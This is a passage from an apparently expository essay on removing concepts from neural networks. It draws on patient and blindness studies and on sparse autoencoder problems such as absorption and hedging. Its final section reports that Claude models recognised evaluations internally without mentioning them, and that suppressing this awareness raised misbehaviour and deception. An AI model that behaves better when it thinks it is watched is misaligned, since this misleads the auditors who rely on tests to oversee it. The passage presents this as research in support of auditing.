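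Anand and colleagues go further and take graded loss to imply that the brain stores knowledge as features. A simulation by Rogers and colleagues shows why this doesn't follow. Their network has one layer of units for visual properties and another for names and verbal statements, connected through a middle layer. They trained it to produce an object's name and description from its picture, and its picture from its name. No unit in the middle layer stands for a property such as "has eyes". They then deleted connections at random. With 10% to 35% of them gone, the network named pictures about as accurately as 15 patients had in 57 testing sessions, and it made similar mistakes. The network and the patients often gave no name, sometimes gave the name of a related thing, and rarely confused an animal with an artefact.

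The network loses distinctive properties first, even though it has no separate store for them, because they depend on smaller regions of the middle layer's possible states. The network has to produce "zebra" only when that layer's state is in a small region, but it has to produce "has legs" across a large region that covers most animals. Damage shifts the state a little, which is enough to leave the zebra region but not nearly enough to leave the region for legs.

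In the simulation, fruits ended up closer to artefacts than to animals, partly because an orange looks more like a ball than like a dog. This explanation therefore predicts that a damaged network should lose the information that an orange is a living thing before it loses the information that an orange is a fruit. The most impaired patients showed this pattern when sorting pictures. They were at or below chance when sorting fruit as living or man-made, but made almost no mistakes when choosing between land animals, air creatures, and fruit and vegetables. The information that survives longest is therefore what a thing shares with its neighbours, which is usually but not always the most general fact about it. The simulation failed to match the patients' drawings in one way, because it omitted more features from artefacts than from animals and the patients did not.

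Suppressing chosen features in a language model is more selective than dementia or random deletion, which damage knowledge of camels, horses and lorries together. A researcher who suppresses "has a hump" leaves nearly everything else in place, so the rest of the network can still supply clues that a patient has lost.

### Damage that spreads to other features

Brain damage can also be more selective. After a brain infection, a patient known as JBR identified 90% of pictures of nonliving things but only 6% of pictures of living things. JBR defined a compass as "tools for telling direction you are going" but said "don't know" when asked about a parrot. The natural explanation is that the brain keeps knowledge of living things in a separate place.

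Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, tested another explanation, first suggested by Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues, that the brain sorts knowledge by type of property and that knowledge of living things depends more on appearance. Forty-two students read dictionary definitions. Half underlined descriptions of how a thing looks, and the other half underlined descriptions of what a thing does or is for. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things and by 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things.

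Farah and McClelland then built a network with 60 units for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge. It learned ten living and ten nonliving things. Each living thing used an average of 16.1 visual units and 2.1 functional units, while each nonliving thing used an average of 9.4 and 6.7. After training, the network could produce the name for any picture and the picture for any name. The table gives its accuracy at this task after damage. Guessing would give about 5%.

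| Units destroyed | Living things | Nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

Damaging this network's visual units removed its ability to name living things but left it able to name most nonliving things, even though none of its units is reserved for living things. Concluding that the damaged units represented living things would be a mistake, and the same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If suppressing a set of features stops the model from talking about birds, those features may represent something that its concept of birds depends on heavily, such as shape.

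More surprisingly, destroying visual units also disrupted the activity of the functional units, especially for living things. In one experiment, Farah and McClelland destroyed nearly all the visual units, left the functional units intact, and measured how well the functional units' activity matched the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1. The score was 0.81 for nonliving things and 0.65 for living things. Each unit in the network relies on input from the others to reach its proper value. A living thing that has lost its 16 visual units has about two functional units left, and these lack the "critical mass" to activate each other. This fits patients who have lost facts about function as well as appearance, such as one who had trouble saying which animal provides wool.

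Suppressing some of a concept's features could therefore weaken others that the researcher left alone. How far the analogy holds depends on how the network's units are connected. Activity in Farah and McClelland's network passes back and forth between the units for ten cycles, whereas in a transformer it only passes forward, so suppressing a feature can weaken only features in later layers.

The simulation also shows that more damage doesn't always produce a worse result. In another experiment, Farah and McClelland cut the connections from names to visual units. With four-fifths of them cut, the network was right about the named nonliving things 66% of the time. With practically all of them cut, it was right 80% of the time. The remaining fifth had sent misleading signals to the visual units, much like the "spoofing" that Li and Janson describe in ablation. A researcher who suppresses most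 of a concept's features might therefore see a larger drop than one who suppresses them all, and wrongly conclude that the last few features were harmful or irrelevant.

Whether a concept fades gradually or collapses can depend on how the network was trained as well as on the kind of concept. Farah and McClelland normally shrank every weight by 2% after each pass through the training data, a method called weight decay, which spreads what the network learns over more connections. When they trained the network without it, damaging the visual units still made the network lose its knowledge of living things first, but the same damage did far more harm.

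### Concepts built without sight

People who have been blind from birth never had the visual features to lose. The evidence doesn't support the philosopher John Locke's view that no explanation could make such a person understand colour, or early educational psychologists' dismissal of blind people's words for visual things as empty "verbalisms". *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) mentions a blind four-year-old who, when told to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, put it in her pocket.

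Bedny and colleagues had 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults each rate 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning. The list included nearly all the common English verbs for looking, such as "peek", and for giving off light, such as "sparkle". To see how much sighted people differ among themselves, the researchers compared both groups with ratings from another 266 people online. The blind and sighted groups' ratings of the visual verbs were indistinguishable. Both groups distinguished "peek" from "stare" by how long the look lasts, and "blaze" from "glow" by how bright the light is.

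One explanation is that blind people remember what sighted people tell them. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested this with 20 blind adults and two sighted groups of 20 and 35. In one task, participants sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these properties to put into words, so if blind people had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

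Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, blind people treated bats as having the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This kind of inference works badly for colour, because related animals often differ in colour and unrelated ones can match. When sorting animals by colour, sighted people put flamingos and pigs together as pink. Blind people's colour piles weakly followed the animals' evolutionary relationships, while sighted people's piles did not.

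The colours of manufactured objects are easier to work out, because someone chose them for a reason. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. A separate group rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job. These ratings correlated at 0.82 with the blind participants' estimates and 0.84 with the sighted participants'. When asked to explain, a sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that colours catch a child's attention.

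Blind people can do this even for objects that nobody has described to them. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, describes an experiment in which 20 blind and 19 sighted adults made similar judgments about the colours of invented objects, based only on what kind of object each was.

These results favour the theory account, on which a person can infer missing features from causes and purposes, but they also show that this kind of inference has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives two examples. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind people could correctly name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Under the tests for removal, their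 knowledge of these colours passes the production test but does worse on the use test.

Similar answers can also come from different representations. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites an imaging study in which blind adults' brains responded differently to things they can't perceive, such as a rainbow, than to either abstract ideas, such as freedom, or things they can perceive, such as rain. Even if the blind and sighted groups give matching similarity ratings, their brains may store the meanings differently. A network's answers may likewise match a person's even though the two represent the concepts differently.

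Blind people can form a concept without an entire source of features, but this doesn't show that a finished concept would survive losing that source. Blind people have had decades to learn from other evidence, while a network gets no chance to adapt when someone suppresses its features at run time. A network that was never trained on images is a closer parallel to a blind person, and Hauptman and colleagues gave their colour task to one, a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated moderately, at about 0.5, with those of both blind and sighted people. For the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours a fairy tale book has than an instruction manual, GPT-4's estimates correlated with blind people's at 0.60, but their correlation with sighted people's, 0.23, was not statistically significant. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about purposes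 or reproduces patterns in text. Suppressing a feature for an object's purpose and checking whether the estimates change would help to decide.

### Do networks use rules or stored examples?

The exemplar account and the rule account predict different behaviour when an object satisfies the rule but looks more like something else. Suppose a learner has met one bird, with feathers, a beak and the ability to fly, and one mouse, with none of these. A new animal has feathers but no beak and can't fly. A learner who follows the rule "anything with feathers is a bird" calls it a bird. If the learner instead compares it with the two stored animals, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the new animal has about a 17% chance of being classed as a bird, because it matches the mouse on two of the three features.

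*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) used this distinction to compare how transformers learn a category from information in their weights and from information in their context, which is the text or other input the model receives when it runs. Transformers trained on artificial data generalised from their weights in a more rule-based way, while their generalisation from context relied largely on comparison with the examples given.

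Models trained on natural language, by contrast, generalised from context in a significantly rule-based way, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. The suggested reason is that language contains a lot of rule-like structure. Further experiments supported this, since transformers first trained on artificial data with such structure also became more rule-based. Language models have become much larger since 2022, so the effect of size and training data is probably a better guide to current models than the original contrast.

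The result means that the effect of suppression may depend on where the model learned the concept. If a prompt teaches a model an invented category with a few examples, the model may classify new cases by comparing them with those examples, and deleting an example from the prompt could change its answers more than suppressing a feature would. If the model learned the category in training, it may have reduced the examples to a rule. But experiments on generalisation only show which answers a network gives. A network that follows the rule "feathers means bird" perfectly could still compute the answer with a dozen overlapping features, and these experiments don't show how many of those features someone would need to suppress.

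Typicality has a similar limitation. Researchers can compare people's ratings of how typical robins and penguins are as birds with the distances between a model's vectors for "robin", "penguin" and "bird". *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) makes a broader comparison of how people and language models balance compactness against detail. For example, a person who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground may lose detail and remember only "big scary dog near kids". The paper measures how compactly a model groups words and how it arranges their vectors, and calls these measures a proxy that doesn't directly capture every aspect of human abstraction.

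A model could match human typicality ratings perfectly without storing prototypes. If it stored memories of individual birds, the robin would still be more typical than the penguin because it resembles more of them. The model could also store a definition, since people rate some even numbers as more typical than others, although "even number" has an exact definition. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to change something inside the model, for instance by suppressing the "flies" feature and checking whether the effect differs for penguins and robins.

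### Are a network's concepts built from parts?

Lovering and Pavlick did make such a change in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022). They took their criteria from Fodor, whose atomism covers only simple concepts. Complex concepts, such as "grey car", are built from simple ones. If a network builds concepts this way, removing one constituent of a complex concept should remove at least part of that concept.

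Lovering and Pavlick made images of 18 kinds of figure with invented names. Each kind combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. A "dax", for example, is made of ovals with smooth edges in a horizontal layout, and a "slup" differs from it only in layout. These concepts therefore have exact definitions, unlike the concepts of a bird or a chair. They tested five image networks, three of them already trained on large collections of pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each network to name the figure, and probes to detect each property.

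The networks did well on three of the four tests. They named about 98% of figures correctly when only the relevant properties changed. Probes trained to detect a property in a few kinds of figure also recognised it in kinds they had not seen, with about 75% accuracy in the hardest version. When Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction that best distinguished the layouts, the layout probe's accuracy fell to around chance, while the probes for shape and edges mostly still worked.

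The fourth test was whether the names depended on the properties. If they did, removing layout should have left the naming classifier unable to tell a dax from a slup. In all five networks, the classifier could still tell them apart far above chance. Removing more directions made the classifier worse at everything, including the properties that Lovering and Pavlick wanted to keep.

They suggest that a network may represent "dax" as its own symbol, alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and use only that symbol for naming. They also warn that the removal may have failed, since they took out only the most prominent direction for each property. These explanations are more similar than they seem. The naming classifier is linear and reads the same edited output as the probes, so if it can still tell a dax from a slup, some information about layout must remain in that output. We could describe that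 information as a leftover part of "horizontal" or as a separate "dax" direction. The original layout probe's failure showed only that this probe could no longer find it.

Lovering and Pavlick also looked for signs that the networks assemble figures from properties layer by layer. Probes could detect the properties in earlier layers than they could detect whole figures, as layer-by-layer assembly would predict. But a network that assembles figures this way and misclassifies an oval as a rectangle should then give the figure the name that goes with rectangles, and on individual images the errors rarely matched in this way before the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this result inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree even if they depend on the same information.

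### Predictions still open for networks

The classical prediction of sudden failure has the least support. Sudden failure didn't appear in semantic dementia, where it was never very plausible, or in Lovering and Pavlick's figures, where it was most likely. But their removal was incomplete, so the prediction could still hold for exactly defined concepts if someone removed every trace of a necessary property.

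It is reasonable to expect everyday concepts to be lost gradually when the damage is broad, but this wouldn't distinguish the prototype account from the example account. A better test would use cases where a combination of features matters and no single feature does. The atomist prediction is almost untested, because neither dementia nor blindness removes one simple concept and leaves everything around it intact. A researcher can at least try to do this in a network by suppressing a single feature.

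The theory account predicts that a model that has lost every visual feature of a fairy tale book could still infer that the book is colourful, as long as it still represents the book as being for children. This is the most worrying prediction for anyone who wants to remove a concept. The evidence from blind people makes it plausible, although they learned to make such inferences over many years, and a model would need to have that ability already when the features are suppressed.

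A single network may also fit several accounts at once. Hauptman and colleagues point out that blind people can learn that school buses are yellow only by being told, but can infer that a fairy tale book is colourful. If a language model likewise stores the first fact directly and infers the second from what it knows about the purposes of objects, suppressing that knowledge would impair its guess about the book but not its knowledge of the bus's colour. Cleanly removing one concept from a model therefore gives researchers little reason to assume that the same method will work on another.

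## Can all of a concept's features be found?

Researchers can suppress only the features they have found. If a model's concept of birds draws on forty features and the researcher has found thirty, the other ten stay active. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and an SAE's features can fail to cover a concept in several ways.

### Splitting

A larger SAE often splits a smaller one's features as well as adding new ones, so that one feature for mathematics becomes separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this "feature splitting" using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. Most of their experiments used Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained on it. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, detecting words that start with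 L took two features, one for a lowercase "l" and one for a capital.

One way to find splits is to train a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. Each probe gets an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the probe misses real cases or reports false ones. If adding a feature raises the score by more than 0.03, that feature counts as part of a split.

Suppression can still work when a concept splits into an uppercase-L feature and a lowercase-l feature, because both are recognisably about the letter L. Someone who suppressed only the lowercase feature would probably notice that the model could still give the first letter of "London", and would keep looking.

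### Absorption

A harder problem appeared in an SAE trained on layer 3. One of its features seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on the word "short". The model can spell "short", and a probe on the same activation detects the S. Instead, a feature for the word "short" itself activates. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, meaning that a specific feature has taken over the content of a general one, which does not activate in that case.

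They checked that the "short" feature encodes the word's first letter. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of "short", and measured how far the score for S exceeded the average score for the wrong letters. Ablating the "short" feature reduced this gap far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

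A search for S features could easily miss the "short" feature, because the cosine similarity between its direction and the S direction is only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Its similarity is about a fifth of the main S feature's, but it is about five times as active, so it adds roughly the same amount of S.

Absorption happens because SAE training penalises total activity. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes elephants from other animals as (0, 1). A text about an unspecified animal then has the activation (1, 0), and a text about an elephant has (1, 1). An SAE with a separate feature for each direction uses both for the elephant text, for a total activity of 2. The total falls to 1.41 if the SAE instead has an "elephant" feature along (0.71, 0.71), because this feature reproduces (1, 1) by itself and the "animal" feature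 can stay at zero.

| SAE | Text | "Animal" activity | "Elephant" activity | Animal reading after ablating "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | Unspecified animal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate features | Elephant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorption | Unspecified animal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorption | Elephant | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

With absorption, ablating the "animal" feature has no effect on the elephant text, because the feature was already at zero there. Later layers still receive the full signal that an elephant is an animal. A researcher who tested only sentences like "the animal slept" would wrongly report a complete removal. Ablating the "elephant" feature instead leaves (0, 0), so someone who wanted to remove only the elephant concept would also remove the information that the text is about an animal.

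In this example, projecting out the direction (1, 0) works where subtraction fails. It takes the animal reading to zero in both texts and leaves (0, 1) for the elephant, because absorption changes when the "animal" feature is active but not its direction. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with four features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE still learned the right direction for the common feature, but its latent for that feature did not activate when the rarer one was present. This favors projection for general concepts, although projection also does more damage to overlapping features.

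To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues count the words for which none of the main features for the first letter activate, the probe detects the letter correctly, and one other feature clearly has the largest ablation effect. That feature's direction must also have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number whose first letter the probe detects correctly. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active features. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed content or where the main feature is only weakened.

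Absorption could also mislead researchers testing theories of concepts. Common animals are more likely than rare ones to have their own SAE features, so suppressing the "animal" feature might leave the model able to classify dogs and elephants as animals but not pangolins. This pattern would come from the SAE rather than from how the model stores animals, yet it would match the prototype account's prediction that atypical members are lost first.

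### Hedging

A smaller SAE may absorb less, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE too small to represent every feature separately mixes correlated features together.

Suppose the SAE has only one feature for all the animal texts, and one in five of those texts is about an elephant. If the feature points exactly along "animal", it reproduces the other texts perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on each elephant text, for an average of 0.20. If it instead goes 0.24 towards "elephant" for every 1 along "animal", the error rises to 0.05 on the other texts but falls to 0.55 on the elephant texts, and the average drops to 0.15. SAE training minimises the average error, so it tilts the feature towards "elephant". *Feature Hedging* reports a simulation with the same proportions, in which the SAE learned a tilt of about a quarter.

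Subtracting the tilted feature from the elephant text leaves roughly (−0.17, 0.72). The animal reading is slightly negative, but most of what is specific to elephants remains. No other feature on the list represents it, so the researcher has nothing else to suppress.

Correlation between two features is enough to cause hedging, even if neither implies the other as "elephant" implies "animal". If the two rarely occur together, the learned direction tilts away from the feature the SAE is missing. To test for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued the training, and measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones. Without hedging, the old directions should not have shifted this way. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still nonzero at 65,536.

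The "matryoshka" SAE reduces absorption. It has to reproduce each activation with its first few features alone, then with a larger set, and so on, which forces general features to stay active. However, the inner sets are in effect very small SAEs, so they hedge more.

### The part no feature describes

Part of a concept can also be in the SAE's error, which researchers usually leave in place when they edit a feature. This error can be small even when many features are missing. If a bridge feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a quarter of the variance on those tokens, leaving it out of the SAE raises the unexplained share of total variance by only 0.0025 percentage points. An SAE could account for 99.9% of the variance and still omit the bridge along with dozens of equally rare concepts. Many of the concepts that developers most want to remove, such as how to make a nerve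 agent, are rare in ordinary text.

Another way to judge the error is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's version and measure how well the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. He also pointed out that an SAE could capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features without dramatically changing the standard prediction score. His estimate is an extrapolation and newer SAEs may do better, but his point about missed features applies to any SAE that researchers judge by its average performance.

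### A second SAE gives a different list

If two SAEs are trained on the same activations and differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights, many features in one have no close match in the other. A list of bird features may therefore depend on the seed as well as on the model.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating matching features from SAEs trained with different seeds changes a network's output in a similar way. The experiments used two image-processing networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, took 128 features from each, and paired every feature with its closest available match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then ablated the feature and, separately, its match. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the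 network's output differed by at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature.

| Network and layer | Features in the SAE | Average active at once | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

Chance doesn't explain the passes, because when Li paired features with those of SAEs whose directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Some features therefore seem to belong to the network rather than to one SAE, but the share varies greatly, and in layer 6 of DINOv2 most ablations had no equivalent in the other SAE.

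Splitting, in which one SAE's feature corresponds to several in another, doesn't seem to cause most of the failures. When Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, the number of passes in layer 6 of DINOv2 rose only from 304 to 345. Pairs with similar directions can also fail, because two features can add the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. In the same layer, 208 of the 512 closest pairs failed.

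Li studied only image networks and trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may be quite different for language models. Still, anyone who plans to suppress a concept using features from one SAE should probably repeat the search with several SAEs. Li also cites work by Gleb Gerasimov and others, who found that the subspaces spanned by features can recur across seeds even when the individual features don't. If that holds for birds, removing the whole space spanned by the bird features would be more reliable than subtracting them one at a time.

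### Do features have smallest parts?

SAE features may have parts. Bart Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one, which produced "meta-features". According to Chanin and colleagues, this method can break a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The direction for Einstein would then contain some of the direction for "physicist", so suppressing a separate "physicist" feature could leave the information that Einstein was a physicist in place, just as ablating "animal" left the information that an elephant is an animal.

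Those three parts would also fit any other German physicist whose name starts with E, so they can't be everything the model encodes about Einstein. And if "Einstein" splits into parts, "physicist" may too, so a complete list seems to require that the splitting stop at some point.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model has a true set of features. They assume that the model builds each activation as a sum of a few features from a fixed stock, which they call atoms. They prove that if the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, any smaller stock that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort at first, but describing a tree in a field then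 takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient in the long run.

On this theory, splitting and absorption are signs that an SAE is too small or is allowed to use too few features at once. Suppose a family has three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for one feature learns a blend that is active for every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general "pet" feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms, so the general feature should return in a large enough SAE.

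Peng and colleagues looked for absorption in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. In one model, an SAE with 512 features had a feature for the initial letter "a" that detected 96% of the cases starting with "ab". The best "a" feature detected only 24% of them in an SAE with 2,048 features, but 95% in one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features at once as the largest one. That could explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in larger SAEs, if those SAEs had too few active features.

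The theory also predicts that many features of a small SAE will appear in larger ones. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. But Li's failed pairs show that features this similar can still have different effects when ablated. The main tests of the theory compare directions and activity, not the effects of ablation, and they don't cover the internal layers of a model that writes text.

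Even if atoms exist, the mathematical guarantee that an SAE will find them covers only common ones. An atom is covered if it is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms the SAE has no room for. A rare atom could require an enormous SAE. In simulations, SAEs found many more atoms than the guarantee covers, but they are still most likely to miss rare concepts.

There is also a case that no set of parts is the correct one. The theory itself supplies one argument for this. When one feature occurs only together with another, an SAE can rewrite the sum without using any more features:

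z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the directions for "animal" and "elephant", z₁ and z₂ are their activities, and λ is any positive number. In the earlier example, the elephant text was (1, 1), or 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). With λ = 0.5 it becomes 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1). Suppression gives different results in the two versions, although Peng and colleagues treat them as equivalent because each feature is active on exactly the same texts in both. Subtracting the "animal" feature leaves (0, 1) in the first version and (−0.5, 1) in the second, so the animal reading is zero in the first and clearly negative in the second. The activations alone don't determine which version contains the true "animal" feature.

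Concepts that vary continuously raise a similar doubt. If a model arranges the days of the year in a loop, an SAE might divide the loop into twelve features or into fifty, and neither seems more correct. Peng and colleagues reply that small sets of features can reproduce such shapes for dates and colours. If so, an SAE can describe a loop, but it could still have divided the loop at different points.

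Other researchers think the natural parts are neurons, the individual units inside a layer. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and argues that the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are active in few cases and that short descriptions can capture what they do. All of a model's neurons can be listed, with no reconstruction error and no dependence on an SAE's seed, but the list leaves out anything the model stores elsewhere, such as in the tokens' starting vectors.

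However, a complete list of neurons doesn't show which of them make up a concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so switching it off to remove the first would also affect the second. Neurons may be easier to interpret than many researchers had thought but still be hard to use for removing a concept.

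When suppressing a concept, covering all of it matters more than identifying its true components. Two different lists of features would work equally well if each spanned everything the model uses to represent birds. So far, neither supporters of atoms nor supporters of neurons have shown how to tell when a list is complete.

### Research without a complete list

The largest interpretability teams no longer treat a complete explanation as their main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year has moved substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include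 misbehaviour by current models that needs investigating now, and models that increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. These reasons concern urgency, so the change isn't evidence that a complete list of a concept's features is impossible, but plans to remove a concept shouldn't assume that such a list will exist soon.

Some newer tools don't rely on a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The method could also help check whether a concept has been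 removed. If the description still mentions birds after a researcher has suppressed every known bird feature, the list of features was probably incomplete. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description that leaves out birds is much weaker evidence that the concept is gone than one that mentions them is that it remains.

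## What does suppressing SAE features take away?

Suppressing an incomplete list of a concept's features can still change what a model writes. The other effects researchers find depend on which test of removal they use. Most have tested whether the model still produces or uses the concept, and only a few have tested whether the concept can still be read out or recovered. The same intervention often passes one test and fails another.

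### French that a model can read but not write

A real experiment closely matches the earlier example of a model that reads a French rental contract but replies only in English. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French-specific SAE feature in Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, suppressed the model's French writing. Its comprehension of French stayed intact, as did its score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The paper concludes that Gemma's understanding of French and its tendency to write it are mechanically separate, and that interventions of this kind bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

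Older results are consistent with this. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one SAE feature at one layer switched the output of two earlier Gemma models from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, with up to 90% success. If one feature can switch the output to French, turning off a similar feature may only switch the output to another language, without removing the model's knowledge of French.

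*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks more like evidence of a lost ability, though its result could also mean that the model had become less likely to write the language. Ablating the two most specific features for a language raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, far more on texts in that language than on other texts. Loss on French text, for example, depends both on how well the model understands the words so far and on how much probability it gives to a French word coming next. A model that understood every word but had become less likely to write French would therefore also have a higher loss.

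In the same experiments, ablating several French features together did more damage than the separate ablations would suggest. The features could work only in combination, but a simpler explanation is that each adds a fixed amount of evidence, as in a prototype, and the loss rises faster as the total evidence falls. Suppose the probability of a French next word is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score is the total evidence for one. If two features contribute 3 each and everything else contributes −2, the loss on a French word is 0.02 with both features, 0.31 with one and 2.13 with neither. Removing both features then raises the loss about seven times as much as removing one.

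The comprehension that survives in Gemma 3 could depend on features that weren't ablated or on the SAE's reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that manipulating features cannot affect this error. Layers before the edit may also have already done much of the processing needed to understand the text.

### Tests that a model no longer mentions

Anthropic has used suppression to find out how its models behave when they don't think they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. If auditors could switch off this awareness, they would get a better idea of how the model behaves in real use.

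In an investigation included in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers suppressed SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. They also used directions that separate prompts describing a scenario as fiction from prompts describing it as real. Transformer's article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that some of these features activated when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Under suppression, the model said much less often that it was being tested and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

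The drop in comments about testing is a change in what the model says. The extra misbehaviour is better evidence that the suppressed representations had been influencing the model's decisions. Neither result shows that suppression removed the model's awareness of being tested. If suppression lowers the share of conversations in which a model mentions a test from 20% to 5%, the model might be unaware of the test in the other 95%, or it might be aware and not mention it.

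A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in about 29% of the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised a test, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. When Anthropic inhibited the internal representation of being tested, the model behaved slightly worse. A similar intervention in Claude Opus 4.7 raised deception by more than it had in earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

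Leftover test awareness would make an audit underestimate misbehaviour in real use, but damage from the suppression could make it overestimate misbehaviour. The amount of damage depends on the feature and the model. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* reports that suppressing a murder-related feature made the model's responses incoherent before the murder rate came close enough to zero. Suppressing test-awareness features didn't do this in the same model, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed far more coherent in similar experiments.

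### Wrong answers about biology

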